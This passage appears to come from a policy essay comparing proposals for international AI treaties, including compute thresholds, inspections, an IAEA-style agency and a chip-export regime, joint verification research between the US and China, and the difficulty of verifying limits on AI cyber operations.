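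The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would run the checks. The main limits are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or train an existing model further with more than 10²³.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed techniques.
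- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The limits on cluster size and training compute work together. Running at a lower numerical precision, and so about two and a half times as fast as the chips in the first illustration, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just under the size limit could therefore train a small model, but could train a banned one only very slowly.

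Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. They would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Foreign officials could interview researchers. A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection, with access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Penalties would range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

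The proposal has six stages. In the first, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration and begin early research on verification. In the second, they would add secure communications, confidential annual disclosures and advance notice of large runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would come fourth, then a period for solving the safety problems, and last the development of superintelligence under safeguards. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles a second-stage measure, but the two countries have skipped most of the first stage.

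The thresholds are guesses, as Scher and colleagues admit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, already took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times their proposed ban threshold. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ban threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. This thousandfold range shows how little is known about where the danger starts.

Critics of the ban on research call it an attack on science. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that without this one, the threefold yearly gain would eventually make home computers dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those instead. This is a strong argument if their estimate of the trend is right. The ban would still not be easy to enforce, because developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers.

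Others fear that an authority that tracks chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The paper answers that superintelligence built by a private company could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That may well be worse, but the Chinese state would still monitor researchers' employment under an international mandate.

They answer those who would rather strengthen defences than stop development by arguing that attackers will probably be ahead for a period, even if engineers can eventually secure all critical infrastructure against AI attacks. The attacks of autumn 2026 partly fit that description, although Britain's cyber agency thought good practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

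Under the draft, a government that suspects a violation needs the Executive Council's consensus for an inspection. China and the United States both sit on the Council, so either could veto a visit to its own territory, a weakness the draft does not discuss. An accused country must explain itself within five days and open the site a day after the Council calls for an inspection. Inspectors could therefore arrive well before a 29-day run ended, but if the accused were China or the United States, they could do so only with its agreement. Without it, the other superpower would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which, according to the draft, both would probably use anyway.

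The plan also depends on an assumption that has weakened with time. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it assumed that existing models could do little to advance AI research themselves. In September 2026 China's standards committee wrote that AI had started to speed up its own improvement. If models can do this, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask models to do, which is more intrusive, and nobody has shown that it works reliably.

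### Four institutions, partly on the nuclear model

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants to make frontier AI development safer rather than stop it. He also expects China to stay outside the agreement, whereas Scher and colleagues put it in charge alongside the United States.

His design starts with national law. Companies would assess the risks before any run above 10²⁶ operations, protect their models better, let auditors examine data centres, and eventually need a regulator's approval to release a model. An International AI Agency would then align these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of the technology. It would develop in five phases: tests by national institutes, closer work in their network, standards agreed at the AI summits, monitoring, and finally trial inspections.

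The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to comply. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries restrict exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield proposes treating advanced chips the same way. Members would first build the register, then add audits and a record of who is responsible for each chip, then require controls in the hardware, and finally refuse to supply large numbers of chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could not rely on its stockpile for long, because chips go out of date quickly.

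Finally, the United States, its allies and their companies would train the largest models together. Belfield models this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States leads. The partners would begin with a pilot, increase their investment if it worked, and gradually absorb private projects. They would negotiate with adversaries only in the last phase, perhaps by sharing edited risk assessments or allowing inspections.

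Belfield answers three criticisms of the nuclear comparison. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on that of nuclear weapons. He replies that tests of each new model will supply the evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software. He accepts this for the finished model, but says that training needs expensive equipment and, by 2030, perhaps 5 gigawatts of power for the largest run. The third is that the IAEA is a failure. He points out that most assessments find it remarkably successful and that 178 states belong to it.

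The second reply is right about training, but it doesn't address what happens to a model afterwards. A given amount of enriched uranium can fuel only so many reactors, whereas one stolen model file can be copied for any number of users. An agency that supervised every training run perfectly could still do nothing about those copies.

Belfield gives three reasons why China would probably not join: general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western fear of espionage. He concedes that the chip agreement might deepen the hostility but argues that it would at least give China a way to earn access to chips, which the existing controls did not. China has less reason to accept that offer now that it can buy some advanced chips under licence without any inspection. If China stays out, the agency can check America's allies but not China, the country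 Washington most wants to check.

The policies and institutions behind Belfield's plan have also changed since he wrote it in September 2024. American reporting rules then rested on an order by President Biden, which Trump has since revoked. The testing network has dropped "safety" from its name, and the summits have turned to spreading AI. The plan could still start with the chip register, which serves American export policy regardless of the president's views on safety.

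### What rivals can study together

Neither side will trust a verification device that the other designed alone. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem during the Cold War and worked together on ways to check nuclear agreements. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI research would allow such joint work, considering whether it might make AI more powerful in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful.

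Verification research does fairly well on these questions. A method for proving how many operations a run used confirms what the developer already knows and does not improve the model. Designing a control inside a chip, however, may require knowledge of how the chip works, and a partner could hide a backdoor and use it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Under the Open Skies Treaty, another precedent, members flew over one another's territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the visitors could see.

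Shared procedures are also fairly safe. Two governments can agree on what counts as an incident, or on a standard for protecting model weights, and still keep their own security arrangements secret, much as countries share encryption standards without sharing keys. The danger is more political, since each government may push for the standard that suits its own companies.

Bucknall and colleagues are warier of shared infrastructure and evaluations. A computing centre for safety research can also be used to train AI for weapons. To estimate what an AI attacker could do to a country's power grid, researchers may need to know the grid's weaknesses, which a hostile government would also like to know. General testing software carries much less of this risk because it contains no information about any country's grid.

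Casper and Mindermann suggest that competitors can often share research without giving up much. Among the cyber research they recommend, this is plausible for tools that speed up repairs, reports of serious incidents, and methods of spotting groups of agents that work together in an attack. It is less plausible for harder tests of a model's hacking skills, or for experiments that retrain an open model to do harm, because a good test of either kind is partly a set of instructions for causing harm. Rivals could share the scoring method and results of such tests while keeping their own tasks private.

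### Why cyber operations are harder to check

Inspectors can check a limit on computing by counting hardware, but a rule on cyber operations restricts an act whose tools are files. A few people with ordinary computers can prepare an attack, using the same AI model that helps defenders find flaws to repair. To confirm that an intelligence agency had no such tools, an inspector would have to read its files, and would learn which flaws it exploits. Unlike a missile, which still works after an inspector has counted it, a secret software flaw loses most of its value once the other side knows about it and can repair it.

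In Scher and colleagues' first stage, Washington and Beijing promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, but they describe no way to check the promise. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues list cyber capabilities among the means countries may use to monitor one another, and allow cyber sabotage of forbidden AI projects. A Chinese engineer who found an American intruder in a data centre's network would not be able to tell whether the intruder was there to verify the agreement or to prepare an attack.

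In the deterrence formula, an attacker's chance of being penalized depends partly on attribution. Suppose a victim notices 60 percent of intrusions and can prove who was responsible for 30 percent of those. The attacker then faces an 18 percent chance of a penalty, below the 25 percent that would deter it in the earlier illustration. To reach 25 percent without noticing more intrusions, the victim would have to prove who was responsible for about 42 percent of those it noticed. AI agents that leave few personal traces are making that harder.
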